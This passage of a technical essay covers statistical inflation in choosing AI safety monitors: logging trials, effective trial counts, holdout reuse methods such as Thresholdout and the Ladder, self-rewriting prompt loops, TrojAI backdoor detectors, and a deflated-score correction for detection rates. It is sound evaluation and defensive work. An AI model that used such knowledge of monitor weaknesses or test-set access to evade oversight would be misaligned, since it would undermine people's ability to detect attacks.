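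Kramár and colleagues also disclose that AlphaEvolve's feedback included some of the long prompts that the rest of the study kept for testing. This weakens the AlphaEvolve probe's results on long prompts in particular. They think the contamination was slight, because the architecture also performed well on a different model with different data. That check provides little evidence about long prompts, because the ordinary attention probe did equally well in it yet missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

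#### Choices made with test results in view

Changing the error weights affected the ranking of monitors more than changing the seed did. At first, a missed attack had a weight of 1, a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50. The resulting thresholds gave few false alarms but let too many attacks through, so the team raised the weight of a missed attack to 5. The team made this change once and published both sets of results.

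| | Error with missed attacks weighted 1 | Error with missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.88% | 2.64% |
| Ordinary attention probe | 0.94% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 1.32% | 2.04% |

The new weights reversed the relative ranking of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team had a good reason to change the weights, because under the old ones the ordinary attention probe ranked third overall despite missing 92% of the attacks in long prompts. The change also made the team's own probes look worse compared with the language model, so it was probably not a search for a flattering result.

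The team wrote eight additional prompts for the language-model monitor and revised some of them after reading the monitor's mistakes. None produced both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the original prompt, so the team kept the original. The paper is inconsistent about whether the prompts' scores came from test or training data, but the effect on the published results should be small either way because the team didn't change prompts.

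Kramár and colleagues chose their final probe after seeing the test results. They rejected a variant with a lower test error (2.50% rather than 2.64%) because its results varied much more between seeds. This did not improve the headline score, but the test sets still influenced which probe they chose.

They also reported a combined monitor in which the probe handles clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one passage, they write that they used validation data to set the thresholds for passing cases on. In another, they write that they varied the thresholds and plotted the results on test data, which they considered acceptable because they were varying only one parameter. This probably inflates the results only slightly, since neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same errors. But their claim that the combination beats either monitor alone rests on the best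 point of that curve, where the error bars are wide.

### What to put in the log

The surest way to count every version tried is to make it impossible to score one without logging it. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes an automated search for trading strategies in which every candidate passes through one evaluation function, so the record is complete. A monitor team can allow scoring on its selection set only through a single script that writes to the log before it displays a result. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) recorded enough for a program to recompute every decision to accept or reject a trading strategy. Any later edit to the record would then show up as a mismatch.

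For a monitor, each entry should contain:

- the date and the person or program that ran the trial
- the model version, layer, design, seed, exact prompt and threshold, with the rule that set the threshold
- the version of the selection set, including its labelling rule and exclusions
- the candidate's score on every transcript
- the reason for the trial, including any earlier result that prompted it
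- the decision that followed.

A shortened log for the made-up case of the ambiguous transcripts might look like this, with each detection rate measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Trial | Candidate | Harmful transcripts | Detection rate | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Attention probe, layer 20, seed 4 | Version 1 (200) | 78.5% | Planned comparison of seeds | Continue |
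| 62 | Same design, seed 5 | Version 1 (200) | 80.0% | Planned comparison of seeds | New leader |
| 63 | Same probe as 62 | Version 1 without ten misses (190) | 84.2% | Ten misses looked ambiguous | Reject, and relabel all 200 without seeing scores |
| 64 | Same probe as 62 | Version 2 (150) | 80.0% | Relabelling after trial 63 | Adopt version 2 and rescore earlier candidates |

Trials 63 and 64 involve no new probe, but they belong in the log because each produced a score that could have affected what the team did next. The reason column also shows where the team used earlier scores to choose later candidates. Such adaptive reuse of the data can inflate scores more than the number of trials suggests.

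Storing a score for every transcript takes little space and lets the team recompute any metric later. This helps because long logs tend to mix metrics. The log for *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) held 545 trials when the study evaluated its planned trading strategies, and 1,620 after further exploration. Most of the trials other than those strategies were scored on other metrics, such as recall, so the study could not use them to measure how much Sharpe ratios varied between trials and used a theoretical standard error instead. Tripling the number of trials made little difference to the correction, raising b(N) from about 3.1 to 3.4.

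Failed, abandoned and exploratory trials should all stay in the log. One reasonable exception is a candidate that nobody could have chosen, such as a monitor given the correct labels to check that the scoring script works. *What survives honest evaluation?* leaves out a similar case, a strategy planted as a demonstration, because its extreme score would distort the correction for the other strategies.

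Researchers still need a log if they publish their final code. As Vaccaro points out, other people can use the code to rerun the version that worked, but they can't see from it which prompts and models the researchers tried before.

### Estimating the effective number of trials

If many of the candidates in a log of 200 trials are nearly identical, counting all 200 overestimates how much luck could have raised the best score. To correct for this, López de Prado and Lewis group trading strategies with similar returns into clusters and count each cluster as one trial. Nobody appears to have tested their method on monitors, but a team could easily adapt it by comparing the monitors' errors instead of returns.

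When two monitors miss the same transcripts, a selection set that happens to contain few of those transcripts raises both scores. If the team drew its transcripts independently, the correlation between the two monitors' measured detection rates equals the correlation between their results on individual transcripts, where a flag counts as 1 and a miss as 0. Suppose two monitors each miss 40 of 200 harmful transcripts. They would share about eight misses if their errors were unrelated. If they share 30, the correlation is 0.69.

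The procedure for a whole log is:

1. List each candidate's flags and misses on the same harmful transcripts, using its own threshold.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ for every pair of candidates and convert it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for identical errors and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.
3. Describe each candidate by its distances to all the candidates, and use a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means to group those with similar lists. Comparing whole lists is less noisy than relying on single correlations.
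4. Try different numbers of clusters and keep the number with the best silhouette scores. A candidate's silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the candidate clearly belongs where it is.

The number of clusters is then a rough estimate of the effective number of trials.

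Other methods can give very different estimates of the effective number of trials. Gençay compared several on automated searches of about 100 trading strategies each. A method based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix gave 6 to 8 effective trials. The Kish formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ̄), where ρ̄ is the average correlation, gave 10 to 32. Counting distinct trading ideas gave 22 to 44. For a team with 200 harmful transcripts and a true detection rate of 80%, six effective trials would imply that the measured rate is inflated by 3.7 percentage points on average, while 44 would imply 6.3.

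The Kish formula comes from survey statistics, where it measures how precisely an average can be estimated from correlated answers. It can badly understate how much luck inflates the highest score. For 100 equally good candidates whose scores all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the formula gives two effective trials. But half of the variance in each score is independent of the others, so the best candidate's score is about 1.8 standard errors too high on average, as much as the best of 16 independent trials.

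*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) tested another estimate of the effective number on 500 simulated strategies. The predicted inflation was within 3% of the actual figure when the strategies were all identical or all independent. Those are the easiest cases, and most monitor searches fall between them.

Clustering can also undercount trials, because it treats each cluster as one trial even though a team that picks the best member of a cluster still gains a little from luck. Silhouette scores also help little when the candidates are all near copies or all unrelated, because there are no real groups to find.

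Adding near copies of existing candidates can lower the estimated number of effective trials, which should stay the same or rise. For 50 candidates with an average correlation of 0.1, the Kish formula gives 8.5 effective trials. Adding 50 exact copies of one candidate reduces that to 3, although the original 50 had the same chance of producing a lucky result. Gençay found a similar problem with the deflated Sharpe ratio, whose threshold for a winning strategy depends on both the number of trials and the spread of their scores. Inserting 30 near-duplicates with average scores into recorded searches lowered the threshold by a median of 0.18 in annualized Sharpe ratio. An automated search that produces many such near-duplicates could therefore make its best candidate look more convincing.

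For this reason, Gençay used the full count when deciding whether to accept a strategy and calculated the effective number only after the search had ended. A monitor team can do the same. If its best candidate still beats the old monitor after a correction based on the full count, the effective number doesn't affect the decision. If the candidate wins only when the correction uses the smaller effective number, the team would do better to collect fresh harmful transcripts than to argue about the clustering.

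## Keeping test data valid during a long search

The formula for b(N) assumes that a team could have listed all its candidates before scoring any of them. But monitor teams usually see which probes scored well, build variants of those, and score the variants on the same transcripts. This adaptive reuse makes each new design depend partly on the quirks of the selection set.

### Fixed lists and adaptive reuse

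Suppose a selection set contains 200 harmful and 200 harmless transcripts, and each candidate monitor flags transcripts by coin toss. Every candidate's true accuracy is 50%. If the team chooses 100 such candidates in advance and keeps the best one, it scores about 56% on this set on average.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a "boosting attack" that inflates the test result far more using the same 100 scores. The team keeps every candidate that scored at least 50% and builds a new monitor that flags a transcript when most of the kept candidates flag it. The kept candidates agree with the labels of these particular 400 transcripts slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines their small advantages.

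| Coin-tossing candidates scored | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 61% |
| 400 | 57% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 81% |

The majority vote of the coin-tossing monitors would still be right only half the time on fresh transcripts, and it adds only one trial to the log. Teams commonly combine real monitor designs that scored well in the same way.

Choosing a classifier's inputs using held-out data can also inflate its score on that data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 random features. The analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign and a minimum size in both sets, then classified examples by a majority vote of the best 500. This classifier scored over 63% on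 the held-out data, although the features were unrelated to the label and no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A team makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if it picks a probe's layers by their scores on the selection set and then reports the probe's score on that set.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives general rates for how error in test scores grows with the number of candidates. If a team scores k candidates from a fixed list on n examples, the largest error in any score is of the order of √(log(k)/n). If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(k/n). Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the error by about 1.4 with a fixed list, and multiplies the worst-case error by 10 when candidates depend on earlier scores.

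### Splitting the transcripts

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. For a team developing a monitor, that means splitting the labelled transcripts into at least a training set, a selection set and a sealed test set.

Developers also need to read the transcripts their monitor gets wrong, and those shouldn't come from the selection set. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) describes a four-way split in which one validation set is open to any kind of diagnosis and a second, smaller one gives only a summary score. A monitor team can read any number of misses in the first and use the second to choose between candidates.

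Transcripts are often close relatives of one another. A red-teamer may write 20 versions of one jailbreak, and a script may fill one template with 50 different topics. If some versions land in the training set and others in the sealed set, a monitor can score well by recognising the template. The team can avoid this by splitting groups instead of single transcripts:

1. Label each transcript with its attack family, its source (the person, dataset or model that produced it) and any template behind it.
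2. Put transcripts that share one of these labels into the same group. If that leaves one enormous group, use the attack family alone.
3. Assign whole groups at random to the parts until each part has its share of harmful transcripts.
4. Search for identical or nearly identical text across the parts, and remove any matches.
5. Store the sealed part where the developers, and any AI agents working for them, can't read it.

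The fourth step matters even when the identifiers don't appear to overlap. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, kept their test questions separate by identifier but later found 12 questions that appeared word for word on both sides of the split. Removing them changed none of the main conclusions, since at most two of the 600 test questions affected any one run.

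Grouping transcripts by family makes the scores noisier. For example, 1,000 harmful transcripts might fall into 50 families of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 between a monitor's results on two transcripts from the same family. A sealed set of ten whole families would have 200 transcripts, but the standard error of an 80% detection rate would be about 6.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if the results were independent. A random split would spread the 200 transcripts over all 50 families and reduce the standard error to about 3.6 points. But the monitor would then have trained on transcripts from every family in the test, so the score would be weak evidence of how well it detects new attacks. A grouped split also makes it harder to interpret a sealed score that is lower than the selection score, because the sealed families may be harder to detect.

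### Procedures that limit what developers learn

A sealed test set is valid for only one use, but a search may last for months. Two procedures let a team use the same held-out data many times by limiting what the developers learn each time. Nobody appears to have tested either on safety monitors.

#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues call their algorithm Thresholdout. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can reach the holdout set (for a monitor team, the selection set) only through a program. Someone first sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each candidate, the program then does the following:

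1. It calculates the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between them with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score. The developers learn only that the two scores are close.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with some noise added, and takes one unit off the budget.
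5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering, even for candidates that don't overfit.

With a threshold of four points, a probe that detects 91% of harmful transcripts in training and 89% in the holdout set would normally be reported at 91%. A probe that detects 97% in training and 86% in the holdout set would be reported at about 86%, and the query would use up one unit of the budget.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a dataset without revealing much about any one record. If no answer depends much on any single transcript, developers can't tune a design to individual transcripts. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their random-feature experiment with Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, which was the threshold. In a second experiment,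 where 20 of the features were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them overfit. But the constants are so large that the theorem as written requires about 55 million holdout examples for 100 candidates, a budget of 10, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment.

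With 200 harmful transcripts and a true detection rate of 80%, sampling error alone would put a monitor's holdout score more than four percentage points from the true rate about one time in six, which would use up budget on a sound candidate. Probes also tend to score higher on their training data than on new data, which would use up the budget quickly. The proof allows any other estimate in place of the training score, so a team could use the score on its open validation set. A one-sided version uses budget only when the training or validation score is too high.

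Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler procedure, SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a candidate's detection rate has fallen below 85%. It stops after a set number of questions or a set number of failures, whichever comes first. Guess-and-Check, a later method for certifying error rates, is also limited mainly by the number of failed checks.

#### The Ladder

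Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards in machine-learning contests. It publishes only the best score so far, and it works as follows:

1. Score the new candidate on the held-out data.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed margin, publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

The Ladder doesn't limit how many candidates a team can test, but when a candidate fails to beat the published score by the required margin, the developer can't tell whether it fell just short or did terribly. With a margin of five percentage points, the published score can improve only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many candidates the team tries. This limits overfitting because the developers' next design can depend only on what the Ladder has published, and there are relatively few sequences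 of scores it could publish. The risk of overfitting from the whole adaptive search is therefore no worse than from testing a long list of candidates chosen in advance.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with k candidates and n transcripts, the error is at most of the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3). For 100 candidates and 200 transcripts that expression is 0.28, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful at the size of most monitor studies.

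Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder calculates the margin from the data. It compares the new candidate with the current best on each example and sets the margin to one standard error of the average difference. Suppose the best monitor catches 160 of 200 harmful transcripts, and a new one catches 14 that the old one missed but misses 6 that the old one caught. Its lead of 4 points exceeds the margin of 2.2, so the Ladder publishes 84%. If it had gained 9 and lost 6, its lead of 1.5 points would have been below the margin of 1.9, and the published score would have stayed at 80%. This rule is equivalent to a significance test at roughly the 15% level. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic, since it doesn't correct for repeated testing.

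They tested this version against the boosting attack on 4,000 random labels. An ordinary leaderboard soon showed a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as chance would produce with a fixed list of random entries. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle data-science contest, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to a valid ranking, but not how much it helps when there is overfitting.

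Contestants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five engineers who talk to each other but run separate Ladders on the same selection set are equivalent to a contestant with five accounts. A team should therefore run a single Ladder for all its engineers and automated searches.

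A team can hide scores from developers and still keep a full log. The scoring script can store each candidate's result on every transcript, as long as nobody reads those results until the search is over.

### Language models that rewrite their own prompts

Hu and Tang measured how much a long search on a small selection set inflates scores. In their main experiments, a language model from the Qwen2.5 family rewrote its own prompt. In each of 20 rounds, the model saw its current prompt and four examples it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions. A program scored these on the selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current prompt, a rule known as greedy acceptance. The selection set stayed the same throughout. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on a separate set of 600 examples.

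Hu and Tang fixed the design and five hypotheses in writing before the main runs began. They took the examples of errors from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They disclose that they finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs started, when 16 of the 336 were complete. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer required (TREC), sorting messages sent to a bank (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Figures in the table are percentage points, averaged over eight runs with greedy acceptance.

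| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation ranged from 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and from 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in Banking77 (p = 0.058). A larger selection set also led to better prompts on TREC, but not on GSM8K. Earlier trial runs had led to the hypothesis that a loop with 16 items would make the Banking77 prompt worse, but the main runs showed no clear loss.

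The formula for a fixed list predicts more inflation than the loops showed. Each loop scored up to 80 rewrites. On GSM8K, where the starting prompt was right about 62% of the time, the best score among 80 equally good and independent prompts would be inflated by about 30 points with 16 items and 7.4 points with 256. The observed inflation was about two thirds of that in both cases. The comparison is rough, because most rewrites were worse than the prompt they replaced and many made the same errors. But 20 rounds of adaptive reuse did far less damage than the boosting attack, and the small selection set alone is enough to explain the inflation.

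In the experiment that most resembles work on an existing monitor, Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, started from a competent prompt that an earlier run had produced and tried to improve it. In the four planned runs with 16 items, the loop reported average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. Real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

Off-the-shelf tools for improving prompts had the same problem. GEPA rewrites a prompt after reflecting on its failures, and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, that score implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77 when the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the two figures were within 3 points of each other. MIPROv2, which searches among a set of prompts written in advance, overstated its gains less, by up to about 7 points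 with 16 items. All these overstated gains come from scores the tools use internally, whereas GEPA's published results were measured on separate test data.

#### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tried three rules that demand stronger evidence before keeping a new prompt, and none clearly beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The first was a significance test at the 5% level. With 16 items, it accepted only 3 changes in 16 runs on TREC, compared with 41 under greedy acceptance, and it lost 7.4 points of real gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. The second rule chose the best prompt on half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. It finished 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average. The third used a pilot run to estimate how large real improvements tend to be, and finished 2.1 points behind. Neither of these last two differences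 is statistically clear.

One possible reason is that greedy acceptance becomes strict by itself. Once a prompt has been accepted with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same items. Hu and Tang suggest this mechanism, although their experiments don't isolate it.

They didn't evaluate the Ladder, but its margin is a mild version of the same kind of test. A team should therefore expect the Ladder to make the published score more accurate, but shouldn't count on it to help the team find a better monitor.

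#### Scoring the result on fresh items

A small set of fresh items made the reported gains more accurate. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' reported gains were too high by 10.8 points on average, and the typical error (the root mean square) was 15.5 points. Scoring just the first and the latest prompt on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used. Applying a shrinkage formula to the existing scores also removed most of the average bias, but left a typical error of 10.7 points.

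An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average real gain was 6.2. With 256 selection items, the loop's own biased report was typically off by 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for an estimate from 64 fresh items. A tiny sealed set is therefore a poor substitute for a large selection set. A team that has only 64 sealed transcripts can use them to catch large inflation, but not to reliably detect a difference of three points.

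None of these tasks involved safety monitoring. The effect of the selection set's size should still apply to monitors, because it follows from sampling error. For a detection rate, the relevant size is the number of harmful transcripts, so a selection set with 16 harmful and 10,000 harmless transcripts belongs in the 16-item column. The exact inflation will vary with the detection rate and the mix of candidates. The result on acceptance rules is less certain to apply, because it depends on how often a proposed change is a real improvement. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the models' proposals were real improvements, and experienced engineers may have a higher success rate.

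### Contests where reuse did little harm

Evidence from detection contests is more reassuring. TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme on trojans, hidden backdoors that make an AI model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Contestants built detectors that examine a whole model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan. Like developers of safety monitors, they tuned a classifier against a limited set of labelled cases.

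*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept its test data hidden from contestants. Teams received a public set of training models and submitted their detectors as software packages. NIST ran these on hidden models, inside virtual machines with no network connection, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. It limited how often each team could submit. NIST also provided a separate server, with only public training models on it, where teams could check that their software ran, so debugging revealed nothing about the hidden models. A team developing a monitor could copy this arrangement with little effort.

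The image-classification round of February 2021 used 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Contestants saw their test scores repeatedly but got no such feedback from the holdout models, so if they had been fitting their detectors to the test models, their test scores should have been better than their holdout scores. The analysts found no clear gap of that kind, but they did find overfitting to the training models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the test and holdout models. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets.

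This evidence is limited. The published graphs cover one round and three streams of submissions, one of which never came close to the target score. The analysts judged the gap by eye. With 288 models in each set, the difference between two accuracies of around 90% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so inflation of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

The detectors' performance dropped much more on models from other rounds. The analysts tested submissions from three successive image-classification rounds on data from the other rounds. One team did well on the second round and another on the third, but each did poorly on the other two. A third team improved over time, and some of its last submissions also worked on models from the first round and, less well, on those from the second. A holdout set drawn from the same round would not have revealed these failures.

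#### Kaggle and ImageNet

Studies of ordinary machine learning had already reached similar conclusions in 2019. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle scores every submission on a public part and a private part of the test data, but shows contestants only the public score until the contest ends. The two scores agreed closely in most contests. Even among the best submissions, where overfitting should be worst, it typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy.

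Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or test sets whose parts differed in kind. In a contest on brain recordings, for example, the organisers had split the data by person. A monitor team that splits its data by attack family faces the same problem in interpreting its results.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the models were overfitted to the old ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old ImageNet set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. With overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy,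 but they lost the least.

#### Why the harm was small

Large test sets explain much of why repeated use inflated scores so little. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so a measured accuracy of 76% has a standard error of only 0.19 points, and the best score among 1,000 equally good, independent models would be about 0.6 points too high. Of the 32 Kaggle contests scored on accuracy for which Roelofs and colleagues list a size, 24 had at least 1,000 examples in the public part of the test set.

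Overlap between models' errors also helped keep the test data valid, because it reduces the effective number of trials. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a pair of models was, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent.

Developers' habits may also protect against overfitting to the held-out data. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who uses this data only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder algorithm. A team that reads every missed case and rewrites its prompt to catch it loses this protection.

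Reusing test data can inflate a setting's score without leading to a worse choice of setting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of runs, the search ended on settings no worse than any it had chosen earlier. It also notes that theory predicts less overfitting from reuse when a task has many classes. Monitor teams can't rely on this effect, because a monitor usually has two classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

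Most monitor teams have a few hundred harmful transcripts, which puts them closer to the exceptional Kaggle contests than to ImageNet. They have more harmless transcripts, but even those can give misleading results when error rates are low. If 100 equally good, independent monitors each have a true false positive rate of 1%, the lowest rate measured on 10,000 harmless transcripts will be about 0.75%. A team that picks the monitor with that rate would expect a quarter fewer false alarms than it will get.

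## Correcting the winning monitor's score

After a search ends, a team can estimate how much luck raised the winner's score and subtract that amount. The simplest estimate needs only the number of candidates and the size of the selection set. More accurate ones use the losing candidates' scores, or every candidate's result on every transcript.

### The expected best of many noisy scores

Suppose all N candidates have the same true detection rate and independent errors, and each measured score is expressed as the number of standard errors it lies above or below that rate. The best score is below x only if all N scores are, which has probability Z(x)^N, where Z(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A single score has a 99% chance of being below 2.33, but the best of 100 has only a 37% chance (0.99^100).

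The average of the best score has no simple exact formula. As N grows, however, its distribution approaches the Gumbel distribution, whose average is its location plus γ times its scale. Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The location is Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N), the level that each candidate has a 1 in N chance of exceeding. The scale is the distance from there to Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)), a higher level that each candidate has a 1 in 2.718N chance of exceeding. Adding these together gives the approximation that Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use for trading strategies:

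expected maximum = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

V is the variance of the scores across candidates, so √V is their standard deviation. The expression in square brackets is b(N), the same multiplier as in the minimum backtest length. For 100 candidates it is 2.53, close to the exact average of 2.51.

In the example of 100 equal candidates, each monitor has a true detection rate of 80% and is tested on 200 harmful transcripts, so its score has a standard error of 2.83 percentage points. If the errors are independent, √V is also 2.83 points, and the winner's score is expected to exceed its true rate by 2.53 × 2.83, or about 7 points.

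Overlapping errors reduce this inflation. Suppose every pair of candidates has an error correlation of 0.8. Two monitors that each miss 40 of the 200 transcripts would then share about 34 of those misses. 80% of the variance in each score would be common to all the candidates, moving their scores up or down together. Only the remaining 20% could put one candidate ahead of another, which lowers √V to 2.83 × √0.2, or 1.26 points, and the inflation to about 3 points.

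If the team calculates V from the scores in its log, V already reflects this overlap. Also replacing N with an effective number of trials would correct for the same correlation twice. With a correlation of 0.8 throughout, the effective number is about five, and using it with the smaller V would give a predicted inflation of only 1.5 points.

A smaller selection set increases the inflation. With 50 harmful transcripts instead of 200, the standard error doubles to 5.7 points, and the formula gives an inflation of about 14 points for independent errors. The exact figure is closer to 13, because the normal approximation ignores the fact that a detection rate can't exceed 100%. For sets this small, or detection rates close to 100%, a team should calculate the expected best score from the binomial distribution.

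### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado use the expected maximum as a hurdle. A strategy that won a search should have to beat the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would show, which they call SR₀. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is

DSR = Z( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) ).

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, not annualized, and T is the number of periods. The rest of the formula subtracts the hurdle from SR, divides the difference by the standard error of SR, and converts the result into a probability.

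A longer record gives a higher DSR for the same lead, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of T. Skewness measures whether extreme returns are mostly gains or mostly losses. A strategy that sells insurance against market crashes has negative skewness, with small steady gains and an occasional large loss. The skewness term increases the standard error for such a strategy, because its Sharpe ratio is less certain than it looks. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are in either direction. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and higher values also increase the standard error.

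For example, if 100 strategies each have ten years of monthly returns (T = 120) and their monthly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.09, the hurdle is 2.53 × 0.09, or 0.23. If the best strategy has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and normal returns, its DSR is 0.96. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the DSR falls to 0.90. If the calculation ignored the search, the hurdle would be zero and the probability would be above 0.998 in both cases.

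quinfer's *Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter, interprets the DSR as a probability of genuine skill after adjusting for selection. That is a loose reading. The DSR doesn't use any estimate of how common skill is, so it is closer to one minus a p-value. It is also stricter than an ordinary test. If 100 independent strategies were all worthless and had normal returns, the best would reach a DSR of 0.95 in only about one search in 700, not one in 20. This is because the hurdle already allows for the average lucky winner, and the formula then demands a further 1.6 standard errors.

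Teams that reuse finance code should check its default settings. The *deflated_sharpe_ratio* function in the Python library fynance sets the variance of Sharpe ratios between trials to 1 unless the user supplies a value. With daily returns and 100 trials, a strategy would then have to beat a daily Sharpe ratio of 2.5, which no real strategy could do.

### A version for detection rates

The same reasoning gives a test for monitors, though this is an adaptation that nobody appears to have tried on them.

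| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Adaptation for a detection rate |
|---|---|
| The winner's Sharpe ratio | The winner's lead over the old monitor on the same harmful transcripts |
| A worthless strategy, with a true ratio of zero | A candidate no better than the old monitor, with a true lead of zero |
| Variance of Sharpe ratios across trials | Variance of detection rates across candidates |
| Number of returns | Number of harmful transcripts |
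| Skewness and kurtosis | Not needed |

The correction for a detection rate has no skewness or kurtosis terms because a detection rate is an average of ones and zeros. The correction for a Sharpe ratio includes them because its denominator is an estimated standard deviation, which extreme returns make unreliable.

A candidate should be compared with the old monitor because zero skill is too easy to beat. At a false positive rate of 1%, flagging transcripts at random would detect 1% of the harmful ones, so a candidate that detects 60% would almost certainly beat random flagging even if the old monitor detects 80%.

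Let g be the number of harmful transcripts that the winner catches and the old monitor misses, and l the number that the old monitor catches and the winner misses. With n harmful transcripts, the lead is (g − l)/n, and its standard error is √(g + l − (g − l)²/n)/n. The deflated probability is then

Z( (lead − √V × b(N)) / standard error of the lead ).

Suppose the winner of the 100 candidates catches 174 of the 200 transcripts and the old monitor catches 160. The winner catches 22 that the old monitor misses and misses 8 that the old monitor catches, so it leads by 7 points with a standard error of 2.7. If we ignored the search, the probability that the winner is really better would be about 99.5%. If the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the hurdle is 5.1 points and the deflated probability is only 76%. A direct calculation leads to a similar conclusion. If all 100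 candidates were as good as the old monitor and their scores had the same standard deviation, the best would still lead by 7 points or more about 18% of the time.

The test assumes a false positive rate fixed on separate data. If the team sets each threshold on a small sample of harmless transcripts, a candidate can also win because its threshold happened to be too low, and the formula doesn't account for this.

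### Separating luck from real differences

The main problem with this adaptation is that V includes real differences between candidates as well as luck. For normally distributed scores, the best of N scores is on average √V × b(N) above the mean, whatever causes the spread. Subtracting that amount from the winner's score therefore gives roughly the average candidate's score, even if the search found a much better design.

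This is less of a problem in finance, where people usually start by assuming that the strategies are worthless. But a monitor team often tries weak designs alongside strong ones. The more the designs differ in quality, the larger V becomes and the more the formula penalises the winner.

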